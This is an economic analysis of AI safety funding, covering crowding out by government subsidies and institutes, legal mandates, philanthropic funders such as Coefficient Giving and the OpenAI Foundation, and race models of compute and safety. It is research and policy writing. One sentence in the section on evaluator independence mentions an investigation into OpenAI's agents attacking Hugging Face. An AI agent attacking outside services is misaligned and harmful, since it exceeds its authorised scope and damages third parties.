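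Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies of companies. After adjusting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they rejected crowding out but found no sign that subsidies led companies to spend substantially more of their own money.

Two later reviews are more positive. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D* (2021) reports that most studies find subsidies and private research spending rising together, while a minority find partial crowding out. It also finds that research done by public bodies stimulates private research. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of studies and concludes that both subsidies and tax breaks lead companies to invest more.

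However, about 40 to 45 percent of the estimates in earlier reviews show either crowding out or no additional private spending, according to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*. The amount of support may also matter, as some studies find that moderate support encourages companies to do more research but very generous support replaces their own spending.

The largest positive estimate comes from defence. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) finds that when government-financed research in an industry or company grows by 10 percent, privately financed research grows by 5 to 6 percent. More public research in one country also raises private research in the same industry in other countries. In the pure public-good model, foreign companies would instead free-ride on that public research.

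These results don't transfer easily to AI safety. Companies do most of their research to earn money, and public research can make further private research more profitable, for example by solving a basic problem that was delaying several products. Public research on AI reliability could have this effect, because customers pay for reliability. But a company that studies how to prevent a catastrophe gets little of the benefit, so a public discovery may replace some of its research instead of encouraging more.

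Studies of total research spending could also miss a shift from safety to capabilities. If a government paid for $10 million of a developer's safety research, the developer might move $10 million of its own money from safety research to building stronger models. Its total research budget would grow by $10 million, but it would do no more safety work than before.

### Institutes as substitutes and as suppliers of tools

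An institute's tests of a developer's model can replace the developer's own tests or make them more productive. Suppose A wants 60 units of safety at $1 each, as in the example without wealth effects. If the institute runs tests worth 10 units that A would otherwise have run, A cuts its own testing by 10 units, and the total stays at 60.

Suppose instead that the institute publishes testing software that lowers A's cost from $1 to 80 cents a unit. A then buys 75 units, which is 25 percent more safety for the same $60. Someone who looked only at safety budgets would wrongly conclude that the institute had no effect.

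Government testers are most likely to add to a company's own testing when they know something the company doesn't, such as classified details of how someone might build a weapon. The company can contribute access to an unreleased model and knowledge of how it works. Joint testing that combines the two is worth more than either side's work alone. If the institute only repeats the company's standard tests, the company has a reason to stop running them.

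A company may also test its model more because a government institute is about to test it. The company will want to find embarrassing faults before the institute does, and a good result from an outside tester may impress customers. Both effects depend on the institute publishing its findings or having some influence over the release.

Institutes can also displace private effort through the job market. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, a larger public budget will partly raise their pay and partly move them from companies to institutes. The effect on safety then depends on where they are more useful. A researcher who leaves a company may lose access to its newest models but become free to publish and to test several companies' models.

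### A company pays into a government's fund

OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project in February 2026. According to Business Today, this brought the fund to more than £27 million, so OpenAI is supplying about a fifth of it. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert advice. The fund supports work in fields including cryptography, economics and cognitive science.

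The pure model predicts that a company will give less when a government pays for research the company wants. OpenAI instead added its own money to the government's. One explanation is that the fund was already running, so OpenAI could support outside research without paying the fixed costs of setting up its own programme. The institute oversees the selection of projects, and a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grants. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects are chosen and only allows the fund to support more of those that have passed the fund's review.

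OpenAI also gets a private benefit from giving through a government body, because this looks more independent than paying researchers directly and builds goodwill with officials who may later regulate the company. OpenAI argues that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, in which case their work would complement its own research rather than replace it.

We can't tell from this how much the fund increased OpenAI's giving. Without the fund, OpenAI might have given universities the same $7.5 million by another route, or it might have given nothing. We also don't know whether Britain would have put more into the fund if OpenAI had stayed out.

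A fund with a secure public budget may stop asking companies for money, just as the charity studies found that charities cut their fundraising after a grant. To reduce the danger of displacement, Britain could promise to match every pound that companies give above their previous level. This would reward new giving, as long as the matching money didn't come out of what the government would have spent on safety anyway.

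### When a legal minimum becomes the maximum

A mandate makes companies do the work themselves. Suppose a law requires A, B and C in the wide-gap example to spend at least 10 each on safety. A already spends 50, but it cuts its spending to 40 because it now benefits from the 20 that B and C spend.

| Minimum for each | A spends | B and C each spend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
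| 20 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

At a minimum of 25, everyone does only what the law requires, as critics of minimum standards often fear, and A spends half of what it did before. But the total is 50 percent higher than without the law. Any further increase in the minimum adds fully to the total, because no voluntary spending is left to displace.

This assumes that mandated work is as useful as voluntary work. A company that sees no danger has an incentive to meet a spending rule as cheaply as it can, with paperwork if the rule allows it. If the law makes B spend 10 but only half of that improves safety, the total rises from 50 to 52.5 instead of 55.

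Mandates work much better for weakest-link goods, such as security against theft. In the earlier weakest-link example, a law that made C raise its supply from 10 to 30 would lead A and B to follow voluntarily, adding 40 between them. Only C would lose, because nobody would pay it the 9 it needs to break even.

Existing laws mostly require particular activities rather than a set amount of spending. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The leading companies already had frameworks and tested their models, so these rules require less new work from them than from a less prepared company such as xAI.

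Several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws changed what companies write. The updates are weak evidence about whether companies test more, because a company can improve a document without hiring anyone.

A law that holds companies to their own promises could also lead them to promise less. A developer that commits to pausing under certain conditions may face a penalty if it breaks its word, while a competitor that promised nothing would not. The developer can avoid that risk by writing a vaguer framework. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause fits this explanation, though competition alone could account for it.

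A mandate can also reduce what a company gains by doing more than the law requires. If customers see all products with the same certificate as equally safe, extra testing won't help a company win them. If a company can defend itself in court by showing that it met the official standard, extra testing also adds less legal protection. Publishing each company's test results would help preserve the reward for extra effort, since customers could see which companies had exceeded the minimum.

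Unlike a mandate, a voluntary agreement does not directly compel anyone to spend on safety. In the model, B would sign a promise to spend 10 and then gain by spending nothing, because at A's level of provision another dollar of safety is worth only 86 cents to B. An agreement can still matter if it gives auditors access to information that companies previously kept private, since rivals and customers could then react to a broken promise.

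### How to measure displacement in AI

The results for charities and industrial research range from almost complete displacement to a substantial increase in private spending, so researchers can't take a figure for AI from them. To estimate one, they would need to know what each company spent on safety, including staff and computing power, before and after a public programme began, and what it would have spent without the programme.

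Simply comparing public and private safety budgets over time would be misleading. The AI incidents of summer 2026 put pressure on both companies and governments, much as a hurricane raises both public and private giving. If company safety budgets also rose that year, public spending would appear to have increased private spending, even if it had displaced some.

*Crowding in or Crowding Out?*, a study of Czech research subsidies, avoids much of this problem. Officials scored every project, and the study compares companies on either side of the funding cutoff. Projects that just missed the cutoff should be much like those that just passed, so a later difference in the companies' spending probably comes from the subsidy. The data cover 1,183 company-project combinations between 2007 and 2021, with more than four years of records before each project began and more than eight years after.

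The Alignment Project could support a similar study if it kept the scores of rejected applicants and tracked their later funding. The study would show whether a grant replaced money from other donors or helped researchers attract more. But most of the project's money goes to outside researchers, so the study would provide little evidence about how companies respond to an institute that tests their models.

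There are too few companies for this kind of comparison. An institute could instead randomly choose which dangers to test for in each new model, without telling the company in advance which ones it had left out. After testing, it could tell the company what it had covered and record what further tests the company ran. If the company did less testing in the areas the institute had covered than in the others, the difference would measure displacement. The company would have to disclose its own testing in enough detail for it to be counted, and a company that knew about the experiment might behave better than usual while it lasted.

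## What follows when philanthropists are the most committed funders?

A philanthropist can value AI safety far more than a company that sees the same risk, because a donor may count everyone's losses while the company counts only its own. In the simplest model, such a donor could become the sole supplier of safety. Among funders other than companies and governments, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, comes closest to this position. It mainly advises Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, on their giving, and has funded AI safety since 2015.

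### Money paid, committed and pledged

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The expected 2026 total is about 100 times the American safety centre's budget for that year and eight times the budget of Britain's institute after its increase. But grantees will receive some of the money in later years, as with a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, that covers three years.

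Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports totals for technical research alone of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. A single 2026 grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous research on alignment, may exceed the 2025 total. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs.

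The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 but gave only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This sum covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience.

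The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, but even this isn't all for AI safety in the narrow sense. The programme has four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, defending against cyberattacks, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, but the foundation's announcements don't give a separate figure. For comparison, the foundation is giving more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

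By December 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, TMTPost's Chinese-language report on the foundation's tax filing.

The largest sums are still pledges. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, a Swedish report from before the listing, shareholders had to approve the fund, it won't make political donations, and Anthropic hadn't yet published its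 governance details.

| Funder | Announced for all causes | Identified for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn directed in 2025 | $351m committed in 2025, over $1bn expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn over an unspecified period, at least $1bn of it and other grants within a year | Part of a $130m programme |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112bn pledged | No figure |
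| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% of shares, about $75bn at listing | No figure |

If 1 percent of the founders' pledges went to AI safety, that would be about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. But charities for global health and animal welfare are also hoping for this money, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Observer also lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the funders of research into whether AI could threaten humanity, but gives no total for him. Without totals for Tallinn and for donors on Anthropic's staff, we can't calculate Coefficient Giving's share of all philanthropic funding, but its expected commitments for 2026 are more than seven times the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million resilience programme.

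### What a small gift frees

Suppose a large funder wants a field to have $60 million and will pay whatever others don't. If a small donor gives $10 million, the large funder gives only $50 million, and the field still gets $60 million. In effect, the small donor has paid for whatever the large funder does with the $10 million it saved.

Coefficient Giving's letter describes reasoning that can produce this result. The organisation tries to move money between areas until the last dollar in each does about the same amount of good. When another donor gives to AI safety, the gift uses up one of the better opportunities there, so some of Coefficient Giving's money should move elsewhere, perhaps to malaria prevention. A small donor who shares its priorities loses little from this shift, but a donor who cares only about AI safety may have achieved almost nothing.

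Displacement will usually be partial because the gift also leaves the large funder with more to spend overall. Coefficient Giving committed about a third of its 2025 giving to AI safety. If it treated a $10 million gift as an addition to its own budget and divided it the same way, the field would gain about $3.3 million. The table compares this with other possible responses.

| Large funder's response to a $10m gift | Its own spending on AI safety | Field's total |
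|---|---|---|
| Keeps the field's total at $60m | $50m | $60m |
| Returns a third of the saved money to AI safety | $53.3m | $63.3m |
| Keeps its own AI safety budget fixed | $60m | $70m |
| Takes the gift as evidence of demand and adds $5m | $65m | $75m |

Coefficient Giving's recent growth suggests that it doesn't have a fixed target. It has plenty of money, and it says that staff time limits what it can achieve more than anything else. Supporting a project that its staff have already approved saves it money, so donors contribute something scarcer when they find and check good projects that its staff had no time to consider.

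### Blind spots, independence and demand

Gifts to projects that the large funder would never support don't displace any of its funding. The same issue arose in global health when Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends charities in that field. In a discussion of *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, one commenter suggested that other donors consider supporting different charity evaluators and research on different approaches. Supporting projects that the large funder left out only helps if it was wrong to leave them out, so a small donor should try to find out why it did.

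A gift can be valuable even when it doesn't increase a grantee's budget. Suppose an evaluator needs $10 million a year and a single funder pays all of it. If other donors replace $4 million of this, the evaluator's budget stays the same, but it could now survive losing its largest funder by shrinking. It also has less reason to fear that publishing a finding this funder dislikes would force it to close.

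Small gifts may also lead a large funder to give more. If many researchers pay a little towards a testing tool, the funder learns that people want to use it. The funder could learn more from a thousand gifts of $100 than from a single $100,000 gift by the founder's friend.

### Waiting for another donor

When two donors want the same project, each would prefer the other to pay. Suppose each values a new evaluation group at $15 million, and the group needs $10 million to open. Each donor gains $5 million by paying the full cost but $15 million if the other pays. If they can't coordinate, one equilibrium is for each to pay with probability one third. The group then fails to open 44 percent of the time, although either donor would be better off paying for it alone than going without it.

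If the second donor values the group at only $8 million, it will never pay the full $10 million. The first donor knows that waiting is pointless, so it pays alone. Coefficient Giving may often be in the first donor's position, because its commitment to AI safety is well known.

Donors can avoid the problem by agreeing on shares in advance or paying into a common fund. The Alignment Project, for example, chose 60 projects in its first round, as UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes. A common fund needs only one review process and lets each donor see what the others have paid, but it doesn't ensure that they pay enough. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set up in 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient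 Giving committed about 35 times as much in August 2026.

A large funder could also refuse to pay more than half of any grantee's budget. But this works only if other donors believe the funder would let a good project fail rather than pay more, and a funder that cares deeply will find that hard to promise. Coefficient Giving agreed to be Resolution's only funder at first. This let Resolution go from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, but gave other donors little reason to hurry.

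Resolution intends to seek larger sums from several sources once it has results. Coefficient Giving could have encouraged this by offering the extra $52 million only as a match for other donations. Each outside dollar would then have brought Resolution another dollar from Coefficient Giving, instead of saving Coefficient Giving a dollar. But the match might have failed and left Resolution without money it needed for computing power.

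### Give now or wait for the shares to rise?

Donors with shares in AI companies also have to decide when to give. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued that if the charities you care about will soon receive a lot of money, your own dollars are worth more now. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he expected to follow this reasoning in his own giving.

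Suppose the benefit of funding grows with its logarithm, as in the examples with A, B and C, and the field has $1 billion this year and $4 billion next year. An extra dollar then does four times as much good this year as next. A donor should therefore give now if their shares will triple by next year, but wait if they will grow fivefold.

Growth on this scale is plausible. Transformer estimated the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion using Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, about a third of their value at the November listing. Nobody could be sure of that rise beforehand, and part of it may reflect different estimates of the founders' stakes, but it shows why a donor who expects AI companies to succeed might keep the shares.

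Coefficient Giving argues for giving early because organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It wants to build up the field before new donors arrive so that they have enough good projects to support. This counts against waiting for AI to make safety research cheaper, since a group that receives ten times its usual budget in 2028 can't use it well if it has no experienced managers.

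The expected new funding might also be smaller or arrive later than people think. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. But the projection covered all causes, not only AI safety, and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares.

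Nonprofits that plan around a donor's fortune can lose their funding if that fortune collapses. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities that had counted on grants from its Future Fund lost them or faced demands to return the money. Kaufman points out that Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately, so nobody should have to return past donations if the share price falls. Future donations would still shrink, however.

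### When one funder makes most of the decisions

Depending on one funder also means depending on its judgement. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 30 percent of good projects. If three funders judged every project independently, all three would reject only 2.7 percent of the good ones. If they relied on the same advisers and always agreed, all three would still reject 30 percent.

But with more funders, a harmful project is also more likely to find one willing to fund it, which is the unilateralist's curse again. For most safety research, wrongly rejecting good work is probably the greater danger, since a useless paper does little harm. The exception is research that might speed up dangerous capabilities, where wrongly approving a project could do serious harm.

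New donors won't necessarily make different judgements from existing ones. Coefficient Giving offers to advise people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Transformer expects it and similar advisers to receive much of the money from Anthropic's staff. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. If Anthropic's donors follow the same advice as Tuna and Moskovitz, the field will have more money, but its funders will still overlook the same problems.

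Coefficient Giving is aware of the danger. In its 2025 letter, it says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and warns against treating grantees almost as subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan. Berger has also said he doesn't expect his organisation to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That could let unusual ideas through, because grantmakers no longer have to convince a committee, but it also leaves fewer people to catch mistakes.

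### Fortunes that rise and fall with AI companies

Tuna and Moskovitz hold a stake in Anthropic from its 2021 funding round. The stake was worth about $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India, compared with some $21 billion in Moskovitz's fortune and their foundation combined. They moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025, which Tuna said would dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They have no stake in OpenAI.

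This prevents them from profiting personally if Anthropic does well, but a higher share price still gives them more to spend on causes they care about. A person who wants to prevent malaria deaths might be reluctant to weaken a company whose shares will pay for bed nets. The stake was only about 2 percent of their combined resources in 2025, so the effect was probably small then, but Anthropic's value has since increased several-fold.

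The conflict is much greater for the OpenAI Foundation, whose endowment is almost entirely its stake in a company it controls. The foundation says it wants to support independent tests of AI models. If such a test found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the foundation's assets could fall in value by far more than the test cost.

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on their valuations. An accident at a leading company could lower share prices and cut donations just when the world most needed an investigation. But rapid AI progress tends to raise both share prices and the danger, so donations may be highest when the danger is greatest.

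The size of these fortunes also provides a buffer. If the OpenAI Foundation lost 90 percent of its end-of-2025 assets, it could still grant $1 billion a year for more than 16 years. This assumes that the foundation could find buyers for its shares during a crash and would be willing to sell. A small nonprofit that depends on a few Anthropic employees for funding has no such buffer.

### Can evaluators criticise their donors?

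Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. An OpenAI executive might complain that donors with an interest in Anthropic are paying for investigations of Anthropic's competitor. Nothing in the published record suggests that the donors' interest influenced Redwood's findings, but OpenAI's willingness to let Redwood in is only limited evidence of Redwood's independence. A harder test would be whether a group funded by Coefficient Giving could publish damaging findings about Anthropic and keep its grant.

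Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version, acknowledged that many employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to groups that might do the reviews. A reviewer could satisfy the policy by owning no Anthropic shares but still depend on donations from people who own them.

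Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation comes from a rejected group, and there are other possible explanations. Coefficient Giving rejects many proposals, and its staff may not think campaigning for a pause is effective. But the accusation would be easier to dismiss if groups that want to stop AI development had other large donors. Transformer, which reported the accusation, disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it had a conflict of interest too.

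Longer grants help, because a funder can't easily punish a critical report until the grant is due for renewal. Common funds help if independent reviewers choose the projects. Resolution will also use part of its grant to fund other research groups, though that money still comes from Coefficient Giving. These measures would not protect a reviewer whose donors all work for the company it is reviewing. Such a reviewer could refuse their donations, or at least publish how much it receives from them.

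### Do companies and governments give less because donors give more?

The simple model predicts that philanthropy will displace a large amount of other funding. Suppose a philanthropist with a *v* of 80 joins A, B and C in the example without wealth effects. The philanthropist supplies 80 units of safety and A stops supplying 60, so the total rises by only 20. The other 60 units of the donation save A money.

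The published evidence doesn't show companies or governments cutting back as philanthropists give more. As Coefficient Giving's commitments grew, Britain increased its institute's budget and AI companies kept publishing safety papers, with more per month in early 2026 than in 2025. OpenAI also paid into the Alignment Project, arguing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe. But rapid progress in AI and the summer's incidents gave everyone more reason to spend, so companies and governments might have increased their efforts even more if philanthropists had held back.

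Some donations make it cheaper for others to do safety work. In 2019, Coefficient Giving's predecessor gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Those employers may save money on training, but they can also hire more researchers than they could have found otherwise.

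Donors can also take researchers away from companies. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for people who could found ambitious safety organisations, and sees many candidates at leading AI companies. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it can't match the shares that companies offer. If a company doesn't replace a safety researcher who leaves for Resolution, the company's own safety effort falls as philanthropic spending rises. Safety may still improve if the researcher can publish more freely.

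A private funder could check whether its grants displace company spending by tracking the projects it narrowly rejected. If companies often paid for those projects, they would probably also have paid for the similar ones it funded. The funder would have to keep its cutoff private until it had made its decisions, because a company that knew a project was about to win a grant would have no reason to pay for it.

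## Would more compute and market share for safety-concerned developers raise total safety?

A donor or government could help the developer most worried about safety grow, by giving it money or computing power (compute), instead of funding safety work directly. Customers could also help it grow by switching to its products. Whether this makes everyone safer depends on where the resources come from and what else the developer can do with them.

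### Moving money towards the most worried

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that moving income between people who already contribute to a public good doesn't change the total amount of the good provided, even if they value it differently. Economists call this neutrality. The table shows the effects of transfers in the narrow-gap case, where A, B and C each have a wealth of 100 and C contributes nothing.

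| Transfer | A gives | B gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 14.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 from B to A | 52.9 | 4.3 | 57.1 |
| 20 from B to A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 from C to A | 50 | 10 | 60 |

When 10 units of resources move from B to A, A can give 10 more to safety and B 10 less. Each then has the same private spending as before, and total safety is unchanged. Both were content with that combination, so neither has a reason to change it.

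When 20 moves from B to A, B stops contributing to safety. It was giving only 14.3, so it also has to cut its private spending from 85.7 to 80. A is now the only contributor and spends half of its wealth of 120 on safety. Total safety spending rises to 60 because part of the transfer came out of B's private spending.

C wasn't contributing, so a transfer of 10 from C to A comes entirely out of C's private spending. A raises its contribution by 7.1, B responds by cutting its own by 4.3, and the total rises by 2.9. An outside donor would have the same effect by giving A 10 with no conditions or by spending the 10 directly on safety work. In the example without wealth effects, none of these would raise the total.

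Non-contributors may even gain by giving money to a contributor. Faias and colleagues describe a result of this kind by Cornes and Sandler. Suppose the wide-gap case had three companies like B, each valuing another dollar of safety at 86 cents. If each gave A a dollar, A would spend another $1.50 on safety, worth $1.29 to each of them. No company would do this alone, because its dollar would add only 50 cents to A's safety spending.

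Inequality can also help when everyone has the same preferences. *In praise of inequality* (De Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) proved that making incomes so unequal that only the rich provide the public good can raise social welfare.

### Where neutrality fails

Neutrality requires contributors to face the same cost per unit of safety. Suppose B pays 80 cents per unit and A pays a dollar. Before any transfer, A contributes 35.7 units and B 28.6, for a total of 64.3. Moving $10 from B to A lowers the total to 63.6, because A gets less safety per dollar. A donor who backs the most worried developer without checking how much safety it gets per dollar could therefore reduce the total.

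*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that neutrality does not hold, even among identical countries, if contributors consider how their giving changes the relative prices of private goods. A few large AI companies might well consider such price effects, since they buy much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

Neutrality can hold even when developers fund different kinds of safety work. Suppose one developer funds only evaluations, another funds only alignment research, and a third funds both. If money moves from the first to the second, the third can restore both totals by shifting spending from alignment to evaluations. Faias and colleagues explain that neutrality holds as long as contributors like the third link those who fund different kinds of work.

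With warm glow, a transfer can change the total supply of the good. According to Faias and colleagues, it raises the total only if the recipient is more altruistic than the person who loses the money, where "altruistic" means caring about the total rather than about one's own gift.

The theorem has some support in the laboratory. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, experimenters unexpectedly redistributed income among group members, making it more equal in some groups and less equal in others. Total contributions didn't change, as the theory predicts, but individual players adjusted their contributions by less than it predicts.

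### When compute also buys speed

An AI developer can use extra compute to make its models safer or more capable, and a more capable model may add to the danger. Warr's theorem does not include this possibility. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman introduced an influential model of races between AI developers. According to Gan, they showed how the value of finishing first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe.

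Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when someone changes the price of compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of all the developers' performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

*k* × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

and its performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. The term θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems improve.

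The same purchase of compute can make a developer safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. Suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) quadruples both kinds of compute, which doubles its performance. Its odds fall to 4.5 to 1 (82 percent) if θ is 2, but rise to 12.7 to 1 (93 percent) if θ is one half. With identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute for everyone raises safety only if θ is less than α/β.

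A large enough compute subsidy for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies assumes that the developer wants performance only to win. A developer that wanted powerful AI sooner for other reasons might spend the subsidy on speed even after its rivals had fallen far behind.

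### Which developer to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues also let the developers disagree about *k*, which measures how much safety a given effort produces. A developer that believes *k* is high is a low-risk believer, because it thinks a little effort will make disaster unlikely.

In one set of simulations, the true value of *k* is 10. The worried developer knows this, but its rival believes *k* is higher. A donor can halve the price of compute for either of them. Subsidising the worried developer is always safer if the rival is far too optimistic, but subsidising the rival can be safer if it is only somewhat too optimistic. Even the first result holds only if the winner of the race is the only developer that can cause a disaster.

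In a second version of the model, backing the worried developer is the safer choice even less often. The developers agree about *k*, but one believes it would lose more in a disaster. Under many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, it was safer to subsidise the unconcerned developer. A developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up, but a worried one cuts fewer. Helping the unconcerned developer therefore removes its reason to be reckless, and the worried one stays fairly careful anyway.

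These patterns come from simulations, not proofs. All the developers in the model want to win, and they value safety only because they would lose the prize and more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation that cared only about safety would behave differently.

### Fewer firms with more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that the effect of more resources depends on how many firms are racing. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As the industry becomes more fragmented, firms shift resources towards speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them succeeds.

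Above a critical market size, firms race at an expected loss because staying out would cost them even more. Suppose a new AI system has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two firms $100 billion, and would otherwise earn the winner $100 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion. But if its rival is going ahead anyway, a firm expects to lose $60 billion by staying out and $40 billion by joining with an even chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

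Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. An article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that with few competitors, extra resources may let firms invest more in safety as well as capabilities. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain. By this reasoning, helping a safety-concerned developer buy a rival is safer than helping it enter the race as an additional competitor.

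The economists also see merit in a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it might make private firms more cautious. They expect a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly to have a similar effect on its competitors.

### Why three labs race

Gan numerically models a race between three identical laboratories. Each divides its own compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three.

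Safety research adds to a laboratory's stock of knowledge each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05))

where *s* is the share of compute it spends on safety. If the stock is *K*, the danger from its systems is *e*^(−*K*) times what it would have been without any knowledge. A year of research at a 5 percent share adds 1.03 to the stock, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent. Raising the share to 25 percent makes learning only 62 percent faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns.

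Going slower gives a laboratory time to learn more before it reaches each dangerous level, but also exposes everyone to existing systems for longer. Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For a racing laboratory, this hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate. π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning that prize.

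With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the hurdle is 8.3 percent, so the laboratory refuses a month's delay unless the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole race) by at least 0.083. If the three laboratories chose one speed together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Of the 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring harm to the other two laboratories, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

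### How much depends on the assumptions

Like the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the other inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates of real companies. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research and sets κ to match. The contest looks so important partly because it is assigned any of that spending not explained by impatience or harm to others.

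At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle that fits the same race is only 1.7 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because laboratories would race faster than assumed even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate is between 5 and 10 percent. These surveys weren't specifically about a race like this one, but they suggest that a developer with ordinary views would hurry even without competition.

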